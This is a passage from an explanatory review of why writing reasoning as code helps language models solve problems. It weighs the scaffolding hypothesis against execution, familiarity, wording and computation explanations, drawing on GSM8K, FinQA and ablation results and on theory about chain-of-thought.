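# Why program-based prompting helps language models reason: the scaffolding hypothesis and its critics

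## What program-based prompting is and what has to be explained

Program-based prompting is a family of methods in which a large language model answers a question by writing its reasoning as computer code, or something close to it, instead of in ordinary sentences. A large language model is a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given, and the prompt is the text a user supplies. Researchers introduced the best-known of these methods in late 2022 and found that they raised scores on arithmetic word problems and several other tests, sometimes by a lot.

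Researchers still dispute why program-based prompting helps language models reason. According to the scaffolding hypothesis, the form of a program makes the model break a problem into explicit, ordered steps, and so reason better. Sceptics attribute most of the gain to a computer running the program without errors, to the large amount of code in the models' training data, or to the ordinary words that programmers use in names and comments. The dispute is hard to settle partly because of how the methods work.

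### Prompting with worked examples

In few-shot prompting, a user shows a model how to do a task by putting a few solved examples at the top of the prompt and the new question at the end. This involves no further training, so the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, used as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Later work on reasoning usually uses three to eight.

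In the simplest version, each example is a question followed by its answer, and the model has to answer immediately. Models do badly at this when a problem takes several steps. GSM8K is a standard test of such problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. They say the main difficulty is interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on program code, solved 19.7% of the test problems when it had to answer immediately.

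Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The plain version gives only the answer, 11. The new version includes the steps before the answer: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. A model that sees eight examples like this writes out similar steps for the new question before answering it. This method is called natural-language chain-of-thought because the intermediate reasoning is written in ordinary sentences. It raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 19.7% to 63.1%. Small models gained nothing and tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

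### Reasoning written as code

Two groups then, at almost the same time, rewrote the worked examples so that the steps were lines of Python, a common programming language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) did so in *PAL*, short for "program-aided language models". The model imitates the worked examples and writes a short program for the new question. An interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, then runs the program, and whatever it returns is the answer. This method is generally called program-of-thought.

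In Gao and colleagues' notation, a chain-of-thought example is a triple ⟨x, t, y⟩, where x is the question, t the reasoning and y the answer. A PAL example is a pair ⟨x, t⟩ with no answer, because the model no longer has to produce one.

Both groups wanted the programs to stay close to the language of the question. They wanted each variable, a named slot that holds a value, to have a descriptive name like `num_apples_in_basket`, although `a` would work equally well in Python. Chen and colleagues call this semantic binding. In some tasks Gao and colleagues also explained each line in a comment above it, which Python ignores, but they found that comments didn't help further on mathematical problems and kept only the descriptive names there. When Chen and colleagues gave the model an instruction and no examples, it tended to write its reasoning in comments instead of code. They made the comment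 sign slightly less probable in the model's output, which improved results a good deal.

A prompt can also ask for code that is never run. In code chain-of-thought, the model writes a program and then works out in text what it would return, which is called simulation. *Chain of Code* (2023) combines execution and simulation. Python runs the lines it can, and the language model simulates the others, such as a line that calls for a judgement about meaning.

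Papers use different names for program-based prompting. *When Do Program-of-Thoughts Work for Reasoning?* (2023), for instance, uses "code-format chain-of-thoughts" to describe program-of-thought. In any of these papers, the important detail is who or what turns the code into an answer.

### One question in three forms

Gao and colleagues illustrate PAL with a question about a bakery. The bakers make 200 loaves. They sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many are left? The returned loaves go back into stock, so the answer is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

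The natural-language chain-of-thought in the illustration correctly adds the two sales to get 132 and mentions the 6 returned loaves, but then computes 200 − 132 − 6 and answers 62.

The program-of-thought version, with the names shortened, looks like this:

```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

Python runs the last line and returns 74.

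A code chain-of-thought would consist of the same five lines, but no Python interpreter would run them. The model would have to do the arithmetic itself: 200 − 93 = 107, 107 − 39 = 68, and 68 + 6 = 74. This is easy with such small numbers, but with seven-digit numbers the model could make a mistake at any step.

The wrong answer contains no arithmetic errors, since 93 + 39 is 132 and 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. The model reasoned incorrectly by subtracting the returned loaves instead of adding them. Running the program would not have corrected this mistake, because Python would also have printed 62 if the model had written a minus sign before `returned`. The model therefore got the sign right while writing the program, before Python ran it. Listing the returned loaves as a separate named quantity may have made it clearer that they should be added, or the model might have got the sign right in sentences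 on another attempt. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single pair of outputs, especially one chosen to illustrate the method.

An interpreter does fix other kinds of errors. Wei and colleagues quote a model that reasoned correctly about 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, wrote down 3 × 25 × 8, and gave the product as 300 instead of 600.

The general question, then, is whether a model that does better by writing programs has planned better or has only been spared the sums.

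Some early evidence suggests that arithmetic caused fewer of the wrong answers on GSM8K than other faults did. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (weights). In 8% of them, an arithmetic error was the only fault. In 16% the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise correct equation, and in 22% it had left out one step. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood something in the question. A further 34% of the sample contained arithmetic errors alongside other faults, so fixing the arithmetic alone would not have corrected the answer. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the whole test, so its mistakes may be a poor guide to those of better models. But the results for Codex also suggest that arithmetic was the smaller problem. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the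 equations in its chains of thought, its score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%.

### The founding results

Both groups ran their main experiments on Codex, and both compared program-of-thought with natural-language chain-of-thought in the same model. These are the scores that started the discussion, in per cent of problems solved:

| Test | Program method | Immediate answer | Natural-language chain-of-thought | Program run by Python |
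|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Program-of-thought | 19.7 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| FinQA | Program-of-thought | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K | PAL | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | PAL | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |

The two GSM8K comparisons show similar gains, of 8.5 and 6.4 points. The other two gains are several times larger, partly because of how those tests were designed.

FinQA tests the reading of company accounts, with 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of large American companies (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). A solver has to find the right figures in a table or the surrounding text and combine them, most often by dividing one by another. Human experts score about 91%. The questions need little decomposition, since 59% take a single operation and another 33% take two. But the numbers can run into the millions, and the program-of-thought paper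 attributes its 24-point gain mainly to avoiding miscalculation with such numbers. Rounding does not explain the gain, because answers worked out in sentences were accepted if they came within a tenth of a per cent of the right figure.

GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with harder arithmetic. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The story and the steps stayed the same. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL's fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%.

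Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of chains of thought to find out whether large numbers had disrupted the model's reasoning or just its arithmetic. Each pair answered the same question, once with small numbers and once with large ones. In 16 pairs, the wording of the steps was nearly identical. One question was about how many of the 75 cars at a bumper car rink were yellow, and the altered version had 9,318,738 red ones. The model set up the right subtraction without noting that this number was impossible, but gave −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607. Including large numbers in the worked examples raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

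The answer key for GSM-Hard may favour PAL, though. Recomputing more than a thousand answers by hand was impractical, so the researchers took the programs with which PAL had solved the original questions and reran them with the new numbers. Where PAL had failed at first, they sampled more programs until one worked, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. A program that had reached the original answer by luck could therefore have put a wrong answer into the key, and one that favours PAL. The researchers checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct, so the effect is probably small compared with the 38-point gap. PAL's own drop of almost 11 points probably comes from worse programs or faults in the test, since Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits.

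PAL also did better than chain-of-thought on five tasks with little or no heavy arithmetic. In object counting, for example, the model must count the vegetables in a jumbled list of furniture and groceries. The PAL program lists the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds them up. PAL scored 96.7% on this task, against 73.0% for chain-of-thought. On questions about a table of penguins, the scores were 93.3% and 79.2%. Large numbers can't explain these gains, but the interpreter still could, because it counts and tracks positions in a list reliably.

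### What the authors thought was going on

Both papers' explanations rely heavily on the interpreter. In the program-of-thought paper, Chen and colleagues give three reasons why a language model should not do its own calculations: it makes arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers; it cannot solve complicated expressions such as polynomial equations; and it is very inefficient at repeating an operation many times. To illustrate the last point, they note that a model that gets each addition right with probability 0.9 has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about half a per cent, of getting through 50 additions. A program can express the same repetition in a few lines. Consistent with this, the largest gains on a set of algebra questions came on equations, iteration, symbolic problems and combinatorics, while the two methods did about equally well on questions they classed as plain arithmetic, probability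 or geometry.

Gao and colleagues similarly divide the work. They think language models are already good at breaking a problem into steps but often fail to carry the steps out, so PAL has the model break the problem down and uses Python to carry out the steps.

The program-of-thought paper also argues that spelling out a calculation in several steps, with meaningful names, draws out the model's ability to reason and leads to more accurate programs than asking for one big equation. This claim is about writing the program, so if it is true, it would hold whether or not anyone ran the program. Both papers test such ideas with experiments that remove parts of the method.

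The calculator results are consistent with the scaffolding hypothesis. On GSM8K, using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's sentences gained 2.3 points, while switching to programs gained 8.5. If the interpreter helped only by getting the sums right, one might expect the two gains to be about equal. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the calculator, a rigid add-on that has to find equations in free text and misses many of them. Both explanations could be true.

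In the same paper, sampling 40 solutions to each question and taking the most common answer reduced the advantage of programs on GSM8K to 2 points (80.0% against 78.0%), but on FinQA the advantage remained almost 24 points. I conclude only that, in 2022, sampling more solutions written in sentences could also achieve much of the gain from programs on GSM8K, but not on FinQA.

All these scores are out of date as measures of what models can do, but the question of why programs helped remains. A later version of the program-of-thought paper reports that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K when reasoning in sentences and 97.2% when writing programs. On FinQA, the scores were 58.2% and 74.0%. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two methods as starting points of a longer line of work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists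 writing and running code among the ordinary abilities of current systems, some of which run code in the middle of their reasoning.

### Two changes at once

The original comparisons cannot answer that question because they change two things at once. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the trace, which is the intermediate text between question and answer, from the executor, which turns the trace into an answer. Natural-language chain-of-thought uses a trace written in sentences and the language model as executor, while program-of-thought uses a trace written in code and Python as executor. A difference in score between them could come from either change or both.

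A little arithmetic shows how badly this confounds matters. For a question Q, the probability that a model writes a particular trace R and then arrives at answer A is

p(R | Q) × p(A | Q, R).

The first factor concerns writing the trace, and the second concerns executing it. If we assume for simplicity that a right answer always requires a sound trace, and that Python always executes a sound trace correctly, then Codex's 71.6% on GSM8K means that 71.6% of its programs were sound. Its 63.1% when reasoning in sentences is harder to interpret, because the model also had to do the arithmetic, and different combinations of sound traces and correct execution could produce the same score. If it carried out 97% of its sound traces correctly, about 65% of its traces were sound, and writing code improved the reasoning. If it carried out only 85% correctly, about 74% were sound, which means Codex reasoned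 slightly worse in code and the interpreter more than made up the difference.

The calculator result would suggest something near the first figure if the calculator had caught every slip, but Chen and colleagues report that it did not. Code chain-of-thought allows a cleaner comparison because it changes one factor at a time. It differs from natural-language chain-of-thought only in the trace, which is code, and from program-of-thought only in the executor, which is the language model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues tried a version in which Codex had to state the result of its own program, and its score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%.

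## The scaffolding hypothesis and its rivals, stated exactly

The scaffolding hypothesis is a claim about the trace. It holds that a model plans better when it writes its reasoning as a program, whatever later turns that program into an answer. Researchers usually assert parts of this in passing, often next to a separate claim about the interpreter. Put together, the parts make an argument with four premises:

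1. Language models get multi-step problems wrong partly because they skip steps, put them in the wrong order or lose track of quantities.
2. Writing a program makes a model put one operation on each line, name each quantity, and state loops and conditions explicitly.
3. Writing in this way improves the plan itself.
4. A better plan gives more right answers, whoever or whatever carries it out.

Most researchers would agree that models skip steps. Wei and colleagues examined wrong answers from LaMDA and found that the model had left out one step in 22% of them.

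The premise about program form is weaker than it looks, because Python also accepts one-line programs. Chen and colleagues come close to stating the premise when they write that program-of-thought "breaks down the equation into a multi-step 'thought' process" and ties each variable to something in the question. They are comparing it with a single long equation, but a model could answer the bakery question with `print(200 - 93 - 39 + 6)`. Models write short lines because the worked examples use them, or because programmers usually write that way. Python does require a program to define a name before using it, which catches some missing or misplaced steps, but only when someone runs the program. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the case in *Code to Think, Think to Code* when they write that code "enforces logical decomposition", and "encourages" would be safer.

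Most of the dispute is about whether program form improves the plan. A tidy program can still contain a bad plan, as it would if the model subtracted the returned loaves. The model can also name a quantity but give it the wrong value. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures of their method on questions about financial tables and text, and found this error in 47% of them.

The last premise can be false even if the other three are true, because a good plan may be hard for a language model to carry out. A short loop can specify 50 additions, but a model simulating the loop has to write out all 50 and could get any of them wrong.

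### The weak claim and the strong claim

People use almost the same words for two different claims. The weak claim is that explicit steps help language models reason, and the strong claim is that steps written in code help more than the same steps written in sentences.

The weak claim is not specific to code. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), credits chain-of-thought prompting with getting a model to split a hard task into simpler parts, keep track of interim results and take the steps in order. The scaffolding hypothesis attributes the same benefits to programs, but the steps in chain-of-thought prompting are written in ordinary sentences. An experiment that compares a multi-step program with a single equation also bears only on the weak claim, since both versions are code.

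Surveys sometimes assert the strong claim without the comparison it needs. Yang and colleagues write that "code-like structures can enhance reasoning processes" even where running code is impractical. One of their examples is *Chain of Code*, but that method runs every line it can in Python, so its scores can't show what the structure achieves alone. The survey also reports that the benefit varies with the type of problem and that generating code may not help everywhere. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) found that methods exploiting "structure and execution feedback" often score better. This is a correlation across published systems, on software tasks only, and it doesn't separate structure from execution. Anand and colleagues warn more generally that a gain may come from the prompt, retrieved documents or the design of the test rather than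 from better reasoning.

It is also hard to say what "the same steps" means. In the bakery example, the sentences merged the two sales into one total, while the program listed every quantity separately. Making the sentences list every quantity too would make the comparison fair, but it might also remove what code was supposed to contribute. If the advantage of code then disappeared, program form would still have been a useful way to get a model to make the list, but any instruction that produced the same list would work as well. Defending the strong claim requires showing a benefit that remains after the steps match.

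### Four rival explanations

According to the execution hypothesis, models already plan well enough and the gain comes from the interpreter. Gao and colleagues hold this view, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats it. The hypothesis covers more than arithmetic, since an interpreter can also sort a list, look up a position or try every possibility in turn. Gao and colleagues write that PAL hands over "the calculation and some of the reasoning". A gain on a task without arithmetic is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. To count against it, a gain has to persist when no interpreter runs any code.

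Recent work often mixes this hypothesis with scaffolding. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) objects that reasoning in sentences makes a model break a problem down and carry out the operations in one process, which sounds like an argument for the form of code. But it also describes models as often effective at proposing steps and unreliable at computing them. It adds, as a separate benefit, that the surrounding software can inspect and check a running program's intermediate values. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model called THINC that writes no sentences between its blocks of code. Its main argument for this is about execution, although the title suggests scaffolding. The paper says that a single mistake in a sentence can corrupt the result, whereas THINC has to take its answer from the interpreter's output.

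If code improves a model's plans, the familiarity hypothesis attributes the improvement to training. Models have seen a great deal of orderly code, so when they write code they continue orderly text. Gao and colleagues explain one part of their method this way, since they expect meaningful variable names to help Codex because it was trained mostly on programs that had them. If familiarity is the whole explanation, a model trained on little code should gain nothing from writing programs, or should do worse. An invented notation with Python's structure should also fail to help, even if it has one operation per line and a name for every quantity. The scaffolding hypothesis predicts that the invented notation would help, provided the model could follow its rules.

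Another rival hypothesis is that program-based prompts help because of the ordinary words in the code. A line such as `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` is close to an English sentence, and comments often are English sentences. If this is right, replacing descriptive names with single letters should remove the gain, and sentences containing the same words should work as well as the program.

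Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, give some reason to take this seriously, although they studied sentences and not code. They had a model write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, then gave this fixed text to a model that chose the answer. In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9% with no reasoning text and 84.2% with the full text. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy (83.5%). Accuracy was still 78.3% when blocks of three words were shuffled and 69.6% when every word was shuffled. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the right words near each other. The pattern was similar on open-ended mathematical tasks, though the blocks sometimes had to be slightly longer.

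Wang and Wei's finding that order matters little doesn't rule out that models need help with it, because they shuffled the text after a model had written it in order. Their experiment shows what a model uses when it reads finished reasoning, while the scaffolding hypothesis is about what happens as the model writes. A model may well need step two in front of it to work out step three, even if a later reader can manage with the two reversed.

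The last rival hypothesis is that code helps by giving the model more computation. A model does a fixed amount of work for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers. If this were the only reason, code would help when it made the trace longer, and padding of the same length would help as much. Wang and Wei cite a finding that meaningless filler words can replace reasoning steps in some artificial tasks. But in their own experiments, Wikipedia passages on the right topic and of about the right length gave almost no gain. This is evidence against length as a general explanation, at least for text that a model reads rather than writes.

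### What each hypothesis predicts

The distinction that Tong and colleagues draw between trace and executor gives a two-by-two table:

| | Language model carries out the steps | Machine carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps in sentences** | Natural-language chain-of-thought | Sentences translated into code, then run |
| **Steps in code** | Code chain-of-thought | Program-of-thought |

Tong and colleagues treat both stages as random, and Python is the special case where one answer has probability 1. The plan can be written in sentences or code, and a model or a machine can execute it. They compare three of these four combinations and leave out the one where a machine executes sentences, which is awkward because no interpreter can run a sentence. A calculator that corrects the equations in a chain of thought is a partial version of it. A fuller version needs a translator that turns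 the sentences into code without making the plan better or worse.

With natural-language chain-of-thought as the baseline, the hypotheses predict the following for the other three combinations:

| Hypothesis | Code chain-of-thought | Translated sentences, run by a machine | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (strong claim) | Better | Better, but only by removing slips in execution | Better than translated sentences |
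| Execution | No better | Better | Same as translated sentences |
| Familiarity | Better only if the model has seen much code | Better only by removing slips | Beats translated sentences only if the model has seen much code |
| Ordinary words | No better than sentences with the same words | Better only by removing slips | Loses any further advantage if single letters replace the names |
| Extra computation | Better only if the trace is longer | Better only by removing slips | Beats translated sentences only if the program is longer |

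These explanations can all be partly true. Every explanation in the table is compatible with a machine removing slips, but this accounts for the whole gain only under the execution hypothesis.

Some invented numbers show how the predictions work. Suppose that a model writes a sound plan 70% of the time in sentences and 80% of the time in code, and that it correctly carries out 80% of its sound plans in either form. Suppose also that a machine makes no mistakes, that translation loses nothing, and that only a sound plan leads to a right answer. The scores are then:

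- natural-language chain-of-thought: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%
- code chain-of-thought: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- translated sentences: 70%
- program-of-thought: 80%

If code did nothing for planning, the four scores would be 56%, 56%, 70% and 70%.

The total gain in the first case is 24 points, but there is no unique way to divide it between the trace and the executor, because a better trace helps more when the executor is reliable. Changing the trace first adds 8 points, and changing the executor then adds 16. In the opposite order, the executor adds 14 and the trace adds 10.

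Experiments in which the model carries out its own plans can therefore hide an improvement in planning. If a task is so laborious that the model correctly carries out only 20% of its sound plans, it would score 14% with sentences and 16% with code. The 10-point improvement in planning shrinks to a 2-point difference in scores, which a small experiment would miss. The difference could also disappear if models find code harder to follow than sentences. If 80% of the plans in code are sound but the model carries out only 70% of those correctly, code chain-of-thought scores 56%, the same as sentences. So a tie between the two forms of chain-of-thought counts against the claim that code improves answers no matter what executes it, but it doesn't prove that the plans were equally good. Comparing program-of-thought with translated sentences would test the plans more directly, if one could trust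 the translator.

### Why written steps help at all

All of these hypotheses raise the more basic question of why intermediate steps should improve a model's answer when the model gets no new information from writing to itself. The two main lines of theory concern what the network can compute and what data it was trained on.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. One pass can do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence, so it is poorly suited to a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Writing a token gets around this limit because the network takes its own output as input on the next pass and can continue from there.

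Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep every number to a single token, they used arithmetic that wraps around after a fixed prime number. In their written solutions to the first task, each step carries out one operation and copies the rest. For the bakery sum, it would look like this:

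200 − 93 − 39 + 6 → 107 − 39 + 6 → 68 + 6 → 74

Feng and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of layers, a transformer that answers immediately can't evaluate every arithmetic expression unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. Smaller transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Evaluating arithmetic is at least as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, and the proof assumes, as complexity theorists widely believe, that some of those problems lie outside TC⁰. If the transformer can write out its steps, five layers are enough, and its width need not grow with the expression. Feng and colleagues attribute this to "effective depth", the length of the longest chain of dependent computations, which grows with the trace because each written token feeds into later ones.

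Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. For an input of length n, their answers are roughly:

- About log n steps add little. The transformer still can't solve any problem that needs more than a logarithmic amount of memory.
- About n steps let it imitate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states.
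- A polynomial number of steps lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The results showing that written steps expand a transformer's abilities assume a slightly idealised network, and the claim that n steps add new abilities again relies on standard beliefs about complexity classes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, showing that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve.

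None of this favours code over sentences. Merrill and Sabharwal define writing steps as repeatedly applying a function f, which takes the text so far and returns the next token:

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means joining the new token to the end. The tokens can come from any finite alphabet. One could swap every Python keyword for an English or an invented word and the theorems would still hold. Feng and colleagues use mathematical notation, which is neither Python nor prose, and say that by "chain of thought" they mean step-by-step generation in general and no particular way of prompting. The steps need not even be readable. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that feed their internal states back through the same layers without writing anything. With the same number of rounds, these can do every deterministic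 computation that written steps make possible.

If anything, the proofs support writing out a program's execution rather than its code. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, they typically have the transformer imitate a simple machine, with the written tokens recording the machine's state and memory after each step. The five lines of the bakery program contain no intermediate results, such as 107 or 68. A model that writes those lines and then states the answer still has to do the whole sum at once, so the theory gives no reason to expect the program to help much with the sum. This may partly explain why Codex did so badly when it had to give the result of its own programs, since Gao and colleagues added only the final answer after the code in their worked examples. To benefit in the way the theorems describe, the model would have to write out the simulation, or leave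 the sum to a machine.

For every kind of trace, the theorems also leave open whether training finds the suitable weights they prove exist, and whether a prompt makes a model use them. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) objects that an explanation based on depth neglects a model's uncertainty about which task it should do. In the paper's own theory, worked steps reduce that uncertainty and lead the model to divide a hard problem into smaller ones that it mastered in training. This theory is close to the weak claim, and it makes the model's training data important.

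### Could the training data favour code?

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain the value of intermediate steps by the structure of the training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" A Wikipedia page about France names its capital, and the page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen often instead of one it has rarely seen. Prystawski, Li and Goodman call such data local, meaning that things that strongly influence each other appear together and more distant things don't.

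In symbols, suppose a model has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

with the sum running over the possible values of B. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the middle variable reduces error in an idealised model trained only on neighbouring pairs from a chain. For a pair it has never seen, the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. For an estimate built from neighbouring pairs, it gives a mixture of the true probability p, with some weight λ between 0 and 1, and the even spread. If there are two possible answers, p is 0.9 and λ is 0.6, then the direct estimate is 0.5 and the stepwise one is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

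They then trained small transformers on artificial data from ten networks of 100 variables each, hiding certain pairs from the models. Intermediate steps substantially improved predictions for the hidden pairs only when each training sample had shown variables that really were close together in the network. When the samples came from the wrong neighbourhoods, or showed nearly all the variables at once, steps gave little or no benefit. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help either, which is further evidence against extra computation as the whole explanation. Models that chose their own steps did about as well as models that received the ideal ones. (The paper calls the latter "scaffolded generation", but this has nothing to do with program form.)

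The training samples in this experiment all look like lines of code, such as "X42=1", so the experiment can't show whether that format matters. Prystawski and colleagues also caution that their artificial worlds are very simple and that their findings apply best to prompts without worked examples. The original program-based methods relied mainly on prompts with worked examples.

Still, code may have an advantage because of locality. In a well-written program, each line depends on a few named quantities, often defined nearby. A model trained on many such programs would have seen the connection between one line and the next very often. For a problem about prices and quantities, it might therefore predict the next step more reliably in code than in prose, where the same information can be spread over a paragraph and obscured by words like "it" and "the rest". Nobody has shown this in the work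 described here, but the strong claim could plausibly be true for this reason.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, suggest a limit on such an argument. They treat reasoning as a series of transitions between states and ask how many worked examples a simple learner needs to predict the outcome. If every step applies the same rule, as in adding up a column of figures, an example with T steps gives the learner T observations of that rule, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If the rule changes from step to step, as it typically does in a word problem, this saving is no longer guaranteed. Program form can make the steps look alike, since each becomes an assignment to a variable. But Wang and colleagues explicitly separate how a chain is written from the operation it performs, and in their theory the saving depends only on the operation.

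The locality argument also counts against code on some questions. Programs seldom mention the climate of Paris, so a model would learn the connections between such facts mostly from prose. Chen and colleagues likewise conjectured that program-of-thought is not the best choice for commonsense questions. If locality is why code helps, it should help most with procedures that programmers often write down and least with knowledge that people usually express in sentences. The benefit would then depend on the model's training documents, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, and different documents could reduce or reverse it.

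## Which parts of the method matter: steps, names, comments and the interpreter

Both groups that introduced program-of-thought in 2022 also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much performance depends on it. The scores are now outdated, but later papers still cite these ablations as evidence about why programs help, and some of them support weaker conclusions than the two groups drew.

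### Several steps or one equation

Chen and colleagues tried two reduced versions of their method. In one, they replaced the descriptive variable names with `a`, `b` and `c`, which removes semantic binding. In the other, they had the model write the whole calculation as a single equation. For one question about interest, that equation would be

`solve(20000*(1+x)^3 - 2000 - x*20000*3 - 1000, x)`

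whereas the full method defines a variable called `interest_rate` and builds the equation from named parts. Python ran the code in every version. Besides GSM8K and FinQA, they used SVAMP, a set of 1,000 short word problems, such as finding the price of a pack of DVDs after a discount. The scores for Codex, in per cent, were:

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program, run by Python | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
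| Program with single-letter names, run by Python | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| One equation, run by Python | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
| Natural-language chain-of-thought | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
| Immediate answer | 19.7 | 69.9 | 25.6 |

On GSM8K, writing a single equation for Python to evaluate scored 17 points below chain-of-thought, because exact arithmetic didn't make up for having to plan the whole calculation at once. On FinQA, the same method scored more than 18 points above chain-of-thought. Steps therefore mattered most on GSM8K, and execution mattered most on FinQA. SVAMP looks more like FinQA, although the differences are smaller.

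The length of the problems probably explains most of this. Most FinQA questions take only one or two operations, so a single equation is often nearly the whole program, and asking for more steps changes little. Python still helps because the numbers are large.

In the table, Codex scored 26 points higher on GSM8K when it wrote one equation for Python to run than when it answered immediately, and another 26 points higher when it wrote a full program instead. On FinQA, the equation added 33 points and the full program added fewer than 6 more.

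The single equation lacks the full program's intermediate steps, but it also has almost no names, because the numbers go straight into the formula. The version with single-letter names helps to separate the effects of these two differences. On GSM8K, replacing the names with single letters lowered the score by 11.4 points, and then merging the steps into one equation lowered it by another 14.4. The corresponding losses on FinQA were 2.9 and 2.7 points, but these could be chance because its test set has only 1,147 questions.

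Limiting PAL to one-line programs removed much of its benefit on GSM8K, but not all of it. When Gao and colleagues tested this, PAL's score fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. In one of their examples, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent, and the whole program is `return 5 + 2 + 2`. They write that 47.8% is the level of answering immediately, but they report 19.7% for that method, so the one-line programs still scored 28 points higher.

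The choice of worked examples also affects these scores. Program-of-thought and PAL are nearly the same method, and both groups used the same version of Codex, but program-of-thought scored 85.2% on SVAMP and PAL scored 79.4%. One group's single equations even beat the other's full programs on SVAMP. Chen and colleagues picked their examples by trying them on a small validation set, while Gao and colleagues reused examples from earlier work where they could. Chen and colleagues found that, with only two examples in the prompt, the choice of examples could change a score by as much as 7 points. That probably can't explain the 17-point and 18-point gaps, but it could explain the SVAMP differences.

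### Sentences with a calculator

Unlike a single equation, which is executed but has no intermediate steps, chain-of-thought with a calculator has both steps and at least some reliable execution. It scored 65.4% on GSM8K, only 2.3 points above plain chain-of-thought. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to a rigid calculator that missed many equations.

Their other results fit this explanation. The calculator added 0.6 points on SVAMP and nothing on AQuA, the set of algebra questions. A calculator can evaluate 3 × 25 × 8, but it can't solve for an unknown, as algebra questions often require. Other models also gained little. On GSM8K, GPT-3 went from 46.9% to 49.6%, and Google's PaLM from 56.9% to 58.6%.

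If the calculator missed many equations, 65.4% is a lower bound on what Codex could have scored with sentences and perfect arithmetic. That is still higher than the scores of both reduced versions of program-of-thought, so on GSM8K, well-explained steps with incomplete execution helped more than perfect execution of a program with meaningless names. Chen and colleagues report no calculator scores for FinQA, where the comparison would have been most useful because arithmetic seems to cause most of the difficulty. Without those scores, it is hard to tell how much of the 24-point gain on FinQA came from correct arithmetic.

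### Names and comments

When Python runs the program, names and comments can affect the score only by changing which program the model writes.

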